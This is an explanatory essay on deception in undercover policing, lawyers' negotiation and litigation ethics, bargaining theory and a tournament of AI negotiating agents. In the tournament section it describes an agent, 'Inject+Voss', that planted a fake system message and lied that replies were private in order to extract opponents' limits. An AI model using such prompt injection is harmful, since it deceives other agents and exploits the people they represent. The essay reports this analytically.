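Critics wanted the Act to name crimes that nobody could authorise, such as murder, torture and rape. The government replied that a criminal gang could use such a list to test suspected informants, by ordering them to commit a crime on it, and that human rights law already set limits. Critics also wanted a judge to approve each authorisation beforehand, but Parliament only required the authorising body to notify an independent judicial commissioner within seven days. The rules for red team tests of European banks are stricter in this respect, because an outside authority must approve a test's scope before it begins.

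The strongest reason to want outside approval is the conduct of the Special Demonstration Squad, a unit of London's Metropolitan Police that infiltrated political groups from 1968 to 2008. Its officers typically spent several years under cover. Many took the names of dead children without telling the parents. Some had sexual relationships with women who didn't know the men were police officers, and some fathered children. The government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015 to investigate this squad and a later national unit.

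In June 2023 the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Mitting, published an interim report on the years up to 1982. He concluded that the squad's ends had not justified its means, and that it would have ended quickly if the public had known about those means at the time. The second conclusion is very nearly Bok's publicity test, which the squad fails. Senior officers ran the squad and the Home Office paid for it, so its officers had permission from their principal, but neither the public nor Parliament had any chance to debate what they were doing.

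The problem did not end with that squad. Mark Kennedy, an officer in the later unit, spent seven years among environmental activists and had a long relationship with one of them, Kate Wilson. In 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, found that the police had violated her human rights, including the right not to suffer degrading treatment. It thought senior officers had been either extraordinarily naive or willing to ignore what he was doing. Kennedy's work also damaged the prosecutions it was meant to help, and in 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 20 activists because prosecutors had failed to disclose evidence about his role.

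### Lawyers and journalists

American lawyers work under professional rules that forbid dishonesty, deceit and misrepresentation, even when the conduct isn't a crime. Daniel Gatti, a lawyer in Oregon, suspected that a company was helping insurers fraudulently reject medical claims, so he phoned it and pretended to be a doctor interested in working there. The Oregon Supreme Court reprimanded him in *In re Gatti* (2000) and refused to read the rules as making an exception for investigations, even for government lawyers.

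After the refusal, prosecutors who advise undercover police and civil rights lawyers who advise housing testers also risked discipline for other people's lies. Oregon amended its rules in 2002 to let lawyers advise on or supervise lawful covert activity if they believe in good faith that there is a reasonable possibility of unlawful conduct. The amendment gives a lawyer who sends out a tester much more protection than one who makes a deceptive call himself.

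Mark Pautler, a prosecutor in Colorado, had a far better excuse than Gatti. William Neal had confessed to killing three women and was talking to the police by telephone, but wouldn't surrender without a defence lawyer. Pautler thought a real public defender would tell Neal to stop talking, so instead of calling one he pretended to be one, and Neal gave himself up. Pautler didn't correct the lie afterwards, and Neal's actual lawyer found out only later, from the recordings. In *In re Pautler* (2002) the Colorado Supreme Court upheld a three-month suspension, which Pautler didn't have to serve if he completed a year's probation.

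Pautler lied about the one person in the system whom a suspect is supposed to be able to trust, and the lie would work less well on the next suspect who had heard of it. These problems make the case look less harsh than it does if one considers only the danger Neal posed that night. In 2017 Colorado changed its rules to let lawyers direct others in lawful undercover investigations. How far lawyers may mislead courts and opponents is a separate question about litigation.

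Journalists have no comparable licensing body, so the limits on them come mostly from ordinary law. In 1992 two producers from the television network ABC used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and filmed with hidden cameras. The broadcast accused the chain of selling spoiled meat and fish. Food Lion sued over the producers' methods rather than for defamation, which would have required it to show that the accusations were false. A jury awarded it more than $5.5 million, nearly all of it punitive damages for fraud. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $315,000.

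In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), the appeal court threw out the fraud award. The producers had done the work they were paid for, so the lies on their résumés hadn't caused Food Lion to lose the wages it paid them. The court upheld only $2 in token damages, for disloyalty to an employer and for trespass, since Food Lion had let the producers into its back rooms to work, not to film for someone else. The court wouldn't let the company recover for the harm the broadcast did without meeting the standard for defamation. The judgment gives reporters no right to go under cover, but it keeps the damages for doing so small if what they publish is true.

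### Whether the results justify the deception

These methods often do the most harm to people who aren't under suspicion, such as Kate Wilson and the parents whose dead children's names the police took. Even a mild test takes up the time of recruiters and receptionists, who may have done nothing wrong, and a researcher can't ask for their consent without ruining the result.

Defenders of testing reply that people are also harmed when nobody tests. Without testers, a Black renter has to prove discrimination from a single conversation in which she heard a plausible lie. An honest landlord loses only the few minutes a test takes. This defense seems right for paired tests and GAO's calls, but it doesn't apply to an undercover officer's years of false friendship, where the deception itself does harm even if the officer never reports anything damaging.

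Loss of trust also has different effects in the two cases. Landlords who suspect that any caller could be a tester have a reason to treat every caller fairly, which is what the testers want. But members of a lawful political group may stop recruiting or meeting if they start to wonder whether every newcomer is a police officer.

Long undercover work is hardest to defend on the question of supervision. An investigator who is good at deceiving her targets can also deceive her supervisors, and supervisors who like the information have little reason to ask how she got it. A police supervisor may have only what the officer chose to write down, whereas a coordinator of housing tests has two independent accounts of each visit and often recordings. Better records, time limits and prior approval by someone outside the force would all help, though they would make operations somewhat slower and less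 secret. They would do less to control an officer's private life under cover, which he can leave out of his reports and where much of the harm in the British cases occurred.

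## Negotiators who hide their limits and bluff

Unlike an undercover officer, a negotiator normally gives her name and purpose. She most needs to hide the worst terms she would accept, which economists call her reservation price. This is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would take. It depends largely on what each could do without a deal. A firm that can rent a suitable warehouse down the road for $9,000 a month has little reason to pay more for a similar one.

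Suppose a firm would pay up to $9,000 a month to rent a property and the owner would accept $7,000. Any rent between those figures leaves both sides better off than no lease, so they are bargaining over how to divide $2,000 a month. If the firm reveals its limit, the owner can hold out for $8,900, and the firm will still gain slightly by signing. Over a five-year lease, that rent would cost the firm $54,000 more than a rent of $8,000.

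The firm can hide its limit without bluffing, by making low offers and declining to explain them. Its agent would be bluffing if they said that $7,500 was the most the firm could pay.

### What happens when both sides hide their limits

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) models a bargain in which neither side knows the other's limit. A buyer and a seller each write down a price in secret. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price midway between the two. Otherwise, they don't trade. In the simplest case, the item is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller. Each knows their own figure, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

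The best bid depends on what sellers do, and the best ask on what buyers do. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing strategy alone. One equilibrium of this game is:

- the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4

The buyer's formula balances two effects of raising her bid *b* slightly. She makes a few more deals, each worth *v* − *b* to her, with sellers who ask just over her old bid. But she also pays more, by half the increase, on every deal she would have made anyway. Sellers' asks are spread evenly from 1/4 upward, so the number of those deals is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The effects balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning gives the seller's formula.

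A buyer with *v* = 0.8 bids about 0.617 and a seller with *c* = 0.5 asks about 0.583, so they trade at 0.60. If the seller's *c* is 0.6 instead, he asks 0.65 and they don't trade, although a price of 0.7 would have left each of them 0.1 better off.

Under these formulas, the two trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. That happens in about 28% of random pairings, while trade would benefit both sides in 50%. The failed deals are the ones with the least to gain, so the pair still capture about 84% of the possible benefit on average.

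Honesty would produce more deals but leave the honest person worse off. If the buyer with *v* = 0.8 bid 0.8 against the same sellers, she would trade 82.5% of the time instead of 55%. But her average gain would fall by a quarter, from about 0.151 to 0.113, because she would pay much more per trade.

Nobody in this model ends up with a false belief. A seller who knows the formula could use the bid to calculate exactly what the item was worth to the buyer, but by then the bidding is over. So hiding one's limit can prevent good deals even when both sides expect it and neither lies.

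People may also settle on a worse outcome. According to *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), the game has uncountably many equilibria, some of which yield no benefit at all. For example, if every seller asks 1 and every buyer bids 0, they never trade, but nobody can gain by changing only their own offer. People seem to do better in practice. In two experiments reported in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), participants played 50 rounds each, and their bids and asks came close to Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution.

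Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of bargaining rules can guarantee that every mutually beneficial trade takes place. Their result applies when each side's limit is private, nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal would benefit both, either side may walk away, and no outsider adds money.

The reason is roughly that honesty has to be paid for. To remove the buyer's motive for bidding low, the rules must make her price independent of her own bid, for instance by charging her the seller's figure. To remove the seller's motive for asking too much, they must pay him the buyer's figure. With *v* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the buyer would pay 0.5 and the seller would receive 0.8, so someone else would have to supply the other 0.3. Rules can make honesty the best policy without a subsidy, but only by blocking some trades that both sides would want. The theorem therefore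 shows that some good deals will fail whether or not people lie, not that people must lie to bargain.

### Where American lawyers have to stop

Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, on which most states base their own, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person, as ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* explains. The rule still allows some bluffing, because its second official comment excludes certain statements from material fact under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". These ordinarily include estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept.

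The association's ethics committee applied this to settlement talks in Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006). The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) quotes the committee's view that statements about a party's goals or willingness to compromise are ordinarily not false statements of material fact. The same is true of "puffing", or exaggeration that nobody is expected to rely on.

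Imagine a lawyer selling a bakery for a client who would accept $400,000.

| What the lawyer says | The truth | Ordinarily allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| "She won't take less than $450,000." | She would take $400,000. | Yes |
| "It's the nicest bakery in the county." | The lawyer thinks it is average. | Yes |
| "Another buyer has offered $440,000." | Nobody else has made an offer. | No |
| "She replaced both ovens last year." | The ovens are fifteen years old. | No |

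The invented buyer is the awkward case because, like the false limit, he is meant to persuade the real buyer that she can't have the bakery for $400,000. But whether someone else has made an offer is a fact about the world, and there is no convention that buyers should discount such claims. A rival offer is also evidence of what the bakery is worth. In *Kabatchnik v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted that a tenant could sue a landlord for inventing a rival offer. The landlord wasn't bound by lawyers' ethics rules, but a similar test applies in fraud law, which is whether the listener could reasonably rely on what she heard.

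There is a decent reason for drawing the line here. The buyer knows what a working bakery is worth to her, so a lie about the seller's limit won't normally get her to pay more than that, though it may lead her to pay more than she had to or to walk away from a deal she would have liked. A lie about the ovens can get her to pay more than the bakery is worth to her, and she may then be worse off than if she had never met the seller.

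The line is less clear in practice. The law firm Stinson gives the example of a lawyer who wants to say that a company is worth only $10 a share, although his expert valued it at $15. He probably may, because estimates of value are ordinarily exempt. But if he said that his expert had valued the shares at $10, he would be making a false statement about what the expert did.

According to a summary by Ezel, a legal software firm, the California state bar's ethics committee said in a 2015 opinion that lawyers may overstate a client's bottom line. They may not invent an eyewitness, inflate a wage figure, misstate an insurance limit or threaten that a client will file for bankruptcy when they know the client is ineligible. The bankruptcy threat is prohibited, even though it looks like a statement of intention, because it falsely implies that the client can legally file.

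A lawyer can also break the rule by staying silent. *Office of the General Counsel* notes that a lawyer may not settle a case without revealing that her client has died. The exemption also depends on who the lawyer is talking to. The law firm CMM points out that if a judge asks how much a client has authorised, the lawyer may decline to answer but may not answer falsely.

Critics complain that the comment relies on accepted conventions without specifying where lawyers can find them. *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* asks whether it matters if the two sides follow different conventions. It surely does, because someone who doesn't know the convention will take a false limit as a statement of fact. Lawyers are not reliable guides either. In a column for the District of Columbia Bar, Todd describes a study in which many respondents did not recognise a material fact in a negotiation, or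 realise that an omission could be a misrepresentation.

### Whether an expected bluff wrongs anyone

The best-known defence of bluffing is Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), published in the *Harvard Business Review*. Carr compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing but everyone would condemn him for keeping an ace up his sleeve. He argued that the rules of business are mainly legal ones, and that an executive who stays within them may mislead competitors, customers and unions without being a worse person, just as a kind man may be a ruthless card player. He cited the statesman Henry Taylor's remark that a falsehood stops being one when everybody understands that nobody expects the truth.

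Carr's critics replied that business is a poor match for poker. Card players choose to play, know the rules and can leave with what remains of their money. Someone who needs a job or a place to live can't easily walk away, and may not know that a game is going on. Carr's own examples include a job-seeker in his fifties who dyes his hair and gives his age as 45, which Carr treats as permissible. One may sympathise with the man, since the employer would probably have turned him away unfairly, but the employer never agreed to a game in which applicants invent their ages. Carr's argument justifies far less than he wanted it to, though it works much better for two experienced buyers who each know that "final offer" often doesn't mean final.

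James White, a law professor, was more interested in what negotiators do. He published *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980) while the American Bar Association was drafting its model rules. White held that a negotiator must be fair and truthful but must also mislead her opponent, and that even the most honest negotiators mislead others about how far they would go. In *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (1993), Peter Cramton and Gregory Dees quote his claim that success lies in the "capacity both to mislead and not to be misled".

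White's best example concerns a defence lawyer whose client has authorised him to pay up to $100,000. The plaintiff's lawyer says that $90,000 would probably settle the case and asks whether the client will pay it. If the defence lawyer says yes, he loses the chance to settle for less, and the plaintiff might have taken half. If he says no, he is lying, and even hesitating may give the answer away.

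Concealment isn't always enough, because refusing to answer can reveal as much as answering. A lawyer can avoid this by never discussing his authority, whatever it is, so that his opponent learns nothing from any particular refusal. This takes foresight and some self-discipline, and it may irritate people, but it weakens White's suggestion that a good negotiator has to mislead. White also worried that strict rules would put scrupulous lawyers at a disadvantage, because negotiations happen in private and a disciplinary body would rarely catch anyone who broke the rules.

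In *On the Ethics of Deception in Negotiation* (1995), the philosopher Alan Strudler argued that deception about reservation prices can be useful to both sides. Two competent negotiators who don't trust each other can't simply exchange their limits, because each would suspect the other of lying. If they exchange exaggerated claims that both expect and discount, they can signal roughly where they stand and move towards a price without revealing their exact limits. Strudler concluded that this sort of deception need not be wrong at all, though his argument doesn't cover deception about the condition of the goods.

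Dees and Cramton thought Strudler's view was mistaken and potentially harmful to business practice. They held that a negotiator is excused from full honesty when she has no good reason to trust the other side, but that she should try to create the conditions for trust. Both views excuse many of the same bluffs, but Strudler's implies that two experienced bluffers have nothing to put right, while Dees and Cramton's gives them a reason to look for independent valuations, warranties and other ways to make honesty safer.

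Dees and Cramton seem to have the stronger argument. Chatterjee and Samuelson's buyer and seller reach most of the valuable deals by shading their offers, without saying anything false, and it isn't obvious that false statements would help them reach more. Strudler could answer that real bargaining takes many rounds, and that people need to sound firm before they concede. But they can do that by saying "I'm not offering more than that today", which may well be true. His argument also assumes that both sides are competent. A first-time buyer who believes a false "final offer" may leave, and then neither side benefits from the deception.

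### How often people lie when asked

In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) ran two studies, one with 80 people and another with 74 pairs of negotiators, to see how negotiators respond to direct questions about a damaging fact. Nextgov's *How to negotiate with a liar* (2016) reports that none of the negotiators volunteered information that weakened their position when nobody asked, and that when someone did ask, 61% told the truth and 39% lied.

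Asking therefore helped a good deal, but it also led some people to lie who would otherwise have kept quiet. The questions made the negotiators look less honest if we count only false statements, but more honest if we count everyone left uninformed. Those 39% would have broken even the tolerant rules for lawyers, because the experiment involved a damaging fact rather than a reservation price.

In *How to Negotiate with a Liar*, Leslie John concludes from research published in 1999 and 2005 that roughly half of negotiators will lie when they have a motive and an opportunity. She adds that lying can provoke a backlash and make it harder to find terms that suit both sides. Negotiators who lie evidently expect to benefit, but how often they lie doesn't show whether they do.

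The wording of a question also affects how much people disclose. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) found in *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* that recruits in face-to-face meetings disclosed more undesirable information when the question presumed there was a problem than when it presumed there wasn't. A question that presumes a problem makes the asker seem assertive and well informed. The Program on Negotiation's *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation* recommends specific questions to guard against omissions, and outside checks and written warranties to guard against lies. A buyer who gets the ovens guaranteed in writing doesn't have to judge whether the seller is honest.

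### A tournament of AI negotiators

Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes such agents succeed, in a competition where 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent faced every other agent in both roles, such as buyer and seller, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across both rounds.

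The negotiations over the table and the chair were only about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The contracts covered several issues, so an agent could give way on one it cared little about in return for one it valued more. The researchers measured how much each agent got for itself, how much the pair gained together, how satisfied the other agent was, and how quickly they finished. They also had a language model rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding) and separately for dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests), so the same instructions could score high on both.

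Warm agents did better on every measure of value, including the amount they got for themselves, because they reached agreement more often. In the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their conversations were longer and more likely to end without one. Between 31% and 37% of negotiations in the final failed, depending on the scenario, so keeping the other side talking was worth a lot.

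The buyer in Chatterjee and Samuelson's model faces the same trade-off. A lower bid gets a better price if the seller accepts it, but the seller is less likely to accept. Many participants seem to have misjudged this trade-off. Those who entered both rounds wrote less warm and more dominant instructions after seeing how their agents compared with others. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to get much for itself.

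The researchers rated agents for warmth, though, which is different from honesty. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned from listening to extract as much value as it could. It did well at both. Many people would find a human who behaved like that manipulative, so the results are weak evidence that honest negotiators win. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

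A negotiating agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message disguised as an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked them to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". This was a lie, and it worked on many opponents. Whenever an opponent then proposed something worse than it had revealed, the agent asked "How am I supposed to do that?", a question taken from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The agent was among the best at getting value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction.

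Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its aims, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which it should walk away. It relied on hiding this reasoning from the other agent, whereas the most notorious agent relied on deception. NegoMate earned the most points in the contract negotiations, and its opponents were nearly the most satisfied in the competition.

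That comparison slightly favours honesty, because the organisers counted the other side's satisfaction towards the ranking. A firm making a single purchase from a stranger might care only about the price, and Inject+Voss was very good at getting a good one. On the other hand, every negotiation was a one-off, which should favour deception, since a cheated opponent could not retaliate later or warn anyone. The trick is also easier to block than an ordinary bluff, because a developer can train an agent to ignore fake system messages but not to know the other side's true limit. In an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating however badly it is treated.

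*LLM Rationalis* (2025) compared four leading language models with human negotiators and found that the models opened at extreme positions and stuck to fixed targets, while the humans adapted to the situation and worked out their opponent's position. The models occasionally used deceptive tactics. The researchers also reported that better models didn't negotiate better, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for newer ones.

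*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and specially built statistical agents in the same trading games. The people and the language models gained about the same overall, though the models traded more cautiously. The statistical agents gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that the others often rejected. This suggests that whether toughness works depends on how much a negotiator loses when a proposal is rejected, which is little if they can make another a moment later.

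Better agents can also exploit worse ones. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. In another case, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, going $400 over budget even though no one had tricked it into revealing the budget.

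## Litigators preparing against an opponent

A lawyer who bluffs about her client's limit in settlement talks may still have to try the case if the talks fail. American court rules then make her give her opponent much of what he needs to prepare against her, including facts that hurt her client. She can withhold her plans and most of her notes, but she may not lie to the judge.

### What each side has to hand over

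Suppose a delivery driver sues a chain of furniture shops in federal court. He says a loose step at one shop injured his back, and that he can no longer lift anything heavy.

Each side must begin by giving the other certain information without being asked. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 26*, this includes the names of people, and copies or descriptions of documents, that a side may use to support its own case. So the chain must name the employee who will say he put up a warning sign. It doesn't have to volunteer the name of the cleaner who had complained about the step for weeks, because she wouldn't help its case.

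The driver's lawyer can find the cleaner through discovery. Before the trial, he can demand documents, send written questions that the chain must answer under oath, and question witnesses in person (a deposition). But he normally gets only 25 written questions and ten depositions, so he has to guess what the chain would prefer him not to find, and word his questions so that any truthful answer has to include it.

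The chain may refuse to reveal confidential conversations in which it sought legal advice. This attorney-client privilege protects the conversation but not the facts discussed in it. If the shop's manager told the chain's lawyer that she knew the step was loose, the driver's lawyer can't ask about that conversation, but he can ask her whether she knew, and she has to tell the truth.

### The lawyer's own notes

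The privilege doesn't cover what a lawyer learns from outside witnesses. A separate protection, called work product protection, dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). In February 1943 a tug sank in the Delaware River, and five of its nine crew drowned. Three days later the owners and their insurers hired a law firm. One of its lawyers, Samuel Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the four survivors and made notes of what some other people told him. The representative of one of the dead men sued and asked for copies of the written statements and a detailed account of the oral ones. The owners and Fortenbaugh refused, and the trial court ordered them jailed until they complied.

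The Supreme Court sided with Fortenbaugh. It agreed that either side may make the other reveal the relevant facts, but the plaintiff could already get them. The survivors had testified at a public hearing, he could interview them himself, and the owners had answered his other questions. His lawyer admitted wanting the oral accounts only to help him prepare and to make sure he had missed nothing.

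The Court thought that if lawyers had to hand over such material on demand, they would stop writing much of it down. If a lawyer had to write out a witness's account and the witness later said something different, the lawyer might also end up defending the account's accuracy in court. Justice Jackson added that discovery was hardly meant to let lawyers work "on wits borrowed from the adversary".

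The other side can still get written statements if it shows a real need, such as when a witness is no longer available. Blasie notes that the federal rules adopted the doctrine only decades after the case. The rules now also let a witness obtain his own earlier statement on request, so a survivor friendly to the plaintiff could request his statement and pass it on.

The law professor Waits argues against protecting witness statements at all, because protection makes both sides pay to interview the same people, may keep one side from ever seeing the most reliable account, and benefits large organisations most. Waits also thinks lawyers would keep taking statements without it. That seems right about signed statements, since Fortenbaugh could hardly have defended the case without knowing what the survivors would say. It is less convincing about a lawyer's notes on which witnesses seemed shaky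 and what she plans to ask them, because her opponent would learn from them how to prepare.

### Planning a cross-examination

Suppose the chain's lawyer has a film of the driver carrying a sofa up a flight of stairs. Rule 26 exempts evidence from automatic disclosure if a side would use it "solely for impeachment", meaning only to discredit a witness. *Proposed Amendments, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1991) had already included the same exemption in the rule on what each side must reveal shortly before trial. The usual reason is that a witness who knows about the film can fit his story to it. If he doesn't know, he may swear that he can't lift a chair, and the jury can then judge how much of his other testimony to believe.

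The exemption is narrower than it sounds, because a film of an injured man lifting furniture also helps to prove how badly he is hurt. In *Chiasson v. Zapata Gulf Marine* (1993), a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the defence had withheld a surveillance film of the plaintiff. The driver's lawyer can also ask whether a film exists. Many courts then make the defence hand it over, but let the defence question the plaintiff under oath first.

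At the trial, the chain's lawyer cross-examines the driver after his own lawyer has questioned him. She can use leading questions, which suggest their answers, and she will mostly ask ones whose answers she can prove. If she played the film at once, he could say that he had taken strong painkillers that day, or that he spent the next week in bed. So before playing it, she asks questions that sound harmless and gets him to agree that he takes nothing stronger than aspirin, hasn't missed a day at his new desk job, and has lifted nothing heavier than a shopping bag since the accident.

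The driver's lawyer prepares for this by rehearsing hostile questions with his client. If he knows about the film, he may bring it up himself so that the jury hears the explanation before the accusation. Neither lawyer has to say anything false, but each has to work out what the other knows and how he or she will use it, a skill that honest litigators need as much as dishonest ones.

### Duties to the court and to the other side

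The American Bar Association's model rules tolerate some bluffing in negotiations but are stricter about what lawyers do in court. Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer may not knowingly tell a judge anything false or offer evidence that she knows is false. If she later discovers that her evidence was false, she must put it right, if necessary by telling the court. She must also point out any binding legal authority directly against her client that her opponent has missed. She has no general duty to volunteer harmful facts, unless she appears before a judge without the other side present. The rule may treat law and facts differently partly because a published judgment isn't her client's secret.

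Rule 3.4 protects the opponent by barring a lawyer from unlawfully destroying or hiding evidence, helping a witness to lie, or asking most outsiders to refuse to talk to the other side. The chain's lawyer can leave the cleaner's written complaint out of her first disclosures, but she can't shred it or withhold it once the driver has properly asked for it.

These rules still permit one kind of deception, discrediting a witness who is telling the truth. Monroe Freedman, a law professor, gave an example in 1966 of a man wrongly accused of a robbery who admits to his lawyer that he had been nearby a few minutes before it. A nervous elderly woman who wears glasses truthfully testifies that she saw him there. Freedman thought the lawyer should cross-examine her to make her seem mistaken. The questions about her eyesight may be fair, but their purpose is to make the jury doubt something the lawyer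 knows is true. Rule 3.3 doesn't forbid this, since the lawyer asserts nothing false. Justice Byron White wrote in 1967 that a defence lawyer who could confuse even a truthful witness would normally do so.

Prosecutors must reveal much more. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man died, but said his companion had done the killing. The prosecution withheld a statement in which the companion admitted the killing. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not withhold evidence favourable to the defendant that matters to guilt or punishment, whether or not they meant any harm. Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that would discredit a prosecution witness, such as a promise of leniency.

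The duty to disclose evidence reflects a prosecutor's double role. As *Professional Ethics in Criminal Trials* recounts, the Supreme Court had said in *Berger v. United States* that a prosecutor has as much duty to avoid improper methods of getting a wrongful conviction as to use legitimate ones to get a just one. The disclosure duty is weak because the prosecutor decides which evidence is important enough to disclose, and the defence can't easily challenge a decision about a document it has never seen.

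### The aneurysm in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*

In August 1956 two cars collided at a country crossing in Minnesota, killing two people. David Spaulding, a 20-year-old passenger, had a crushed chest and head injuries, and his father sued on his behalf. About a week before the trial was due to start, a doctor working for the defence reported that Spaulding also had an aneurysm, a swelling of the main artery from the heart, which might burst and kill him. His own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers did not disclose the aneurysm, and the case settled for $6,500, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's opinion in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (Gallagher, 1962).

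Spaulding learned of the aneurysm almost two years later, when the army reserve required a check-up. Surgeons repaired the aneurysm, but he permanently lost much of his speech, probably because of the treatment.

The court let Spaulding reopen the settlement, but on narrow grounds. It accepted that perhaps no rule had required the defence lawyers to tell him or his lawyer anything. But he had been a minor, so a judge had needed to approve the settlement. The trial judge thought the two sides stopped being opponents once they had agreed and were jointly asking for that approval. The defence lawyers had received a copy of a petition that left the aneurysm out of its list of Spaulding's injuries, and they had not corrected it. Cramton and Knowles point out in *Professional Secrecy and Its Exceptions* (1998) that the judge approved the settlement 16 days before Spaulding turned 21. If he had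 been an adult, he could probably have sued only his own lawyer and doctors.

Spaulding's lawyer could have asked for the report. He was new to the profession and later said he had taken the defence's silence to mean that its doctor had found nothing new. Cramton and Knowles suggest that he may also have had a tactical reason not to ask. One of Spaulding's own doctors had advised waiting at least a year before settling, and a request for the defence's report might have exposed that advice and endangered the settlement.

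The defence's silence during the negotiations was concealment, since the lawyers exploited a false belief they hadn't caused. They came much closer to deception when they let the incomplete petition go to the judge. They also seem to have acted without their clients' permission. According to Cramton and Knowles, nobody told the individual defendants about the aneurysm or asked them what to do. The Zimmermans employed Spaulding and were driving him home from work when the cars collided, and it is hard to believe they would have risked his life to save an insurance company money.

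But the lawyers would have risked professional discipline by warning Spaulding without their clients' consent. Fischel's *Lawyers and Confidentiality* (1998) described a duty of secrecy so nearly absolute that a lawyer would have to stay silent even if speaking would save an innocent person from a death sentence. In 2002 the American Bar Association changed its model rules to let lawyers reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. A lawyer in the same position today could probably warn Spaulding, but in most states would not have to.

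### When a client means to lie

In a 1966 lecture to lawyers, Freedman also asked what a lawyer should do if a client accused of a crime insists on lying under oath. Warren Burger, then an appeals court judge, and two other federal judges responded by starting proceedings to disbar him. Freedman (2008) recalled in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* that the charges failed after four months.

A defence lawyer is supposed to find out everything she can from her client, keep it secret and be candid with the court. If the client plans to lie, she can't do all three. In *Monroe Freedman's Solution to the Criminal Defense Lawyer's Trilemma Is Wrong*, Gillers says Freedman would give up candour. On Freedman's view, the lawyer should keep trying to talk the client out of lying, and may withdraw if that won't harm his case. *Client Confidences and Client Perjury*, which recommends much the same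 steps, would let her warn him that he might get a longer sentence but not threaten to reveal his secret. If he still insists, she should question him in the ordinary way and rely on his answers in her closing speech as far as good tactics allow, but she may not help him rehearse the lie.

Freedman's main reason is that clients won't tell their lawyers the truth if the lawyers may report it. A woman who killed her husband in self-defence might deny having been in the house, and never learn that she had a good defence. Lawyers would also have a reason to avoid asking awkward questions. A lawyer who doesn't know about a planned lie can't try to talk the client out of it, so Freedman thought a stricter rule might produce more perjury.

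Gillers replies that clients already understand that lawyers can't break the law, and that a client who holds back information in order to lie accepts the risk. To keep lawyers asking questions, he would discipline those who choose to stay ignorant rather than let lawyers assist perjury. He also finds the proposal's limits hard to defend. It covers lies by the client and by the client's parent, spouse or partner, but apparently not by a brother or a child, and it doesn't cover forged documents. It would help a man facing a $250 fine but not a parent fighting to keep custody. Freedman would reveal a client's secret to save a life or to avoid a trial before a corrupt judge, and wouldn't warn clients about this beforehand. Gillers asks why perjury shouldn't be another exception.

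Gillers makes the stronger argument about consistency, but concedes that nobody can know whether Freedman's rule would lead to more accurate verdicts.

Courts have sided with Freedman's critics, and the State Bar of Arizona (1998) reported that none had accepted his view. In 1986 the Supreme Court considered the case of Whiteside, who had killed Calvin Love during an argument about marijuana and claimed self-defence. Whiteside first told his lawyer that he had thought Love was reaching for a gun but hadn't seen one. Shortly before the trial he said he had seen "something metallic". His lawyer warned him that testifying to this would be perjury and that he would inform the court if Whiteside did so. Whiteside then testified that he had believed Love had a gun, but admitted he hadn't seen one. The jury convicted him of murder.

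Whiteside argued that his lawyer had denied him proper representation. Burger (1986), by then Chief Justice, wrote the opinion in *Nix v. Whiteside* rejecting the claim, because a defendant's right to a lawyer doesn't include a right to the lawyer's help with perjury. All nine justices agreed on the result.

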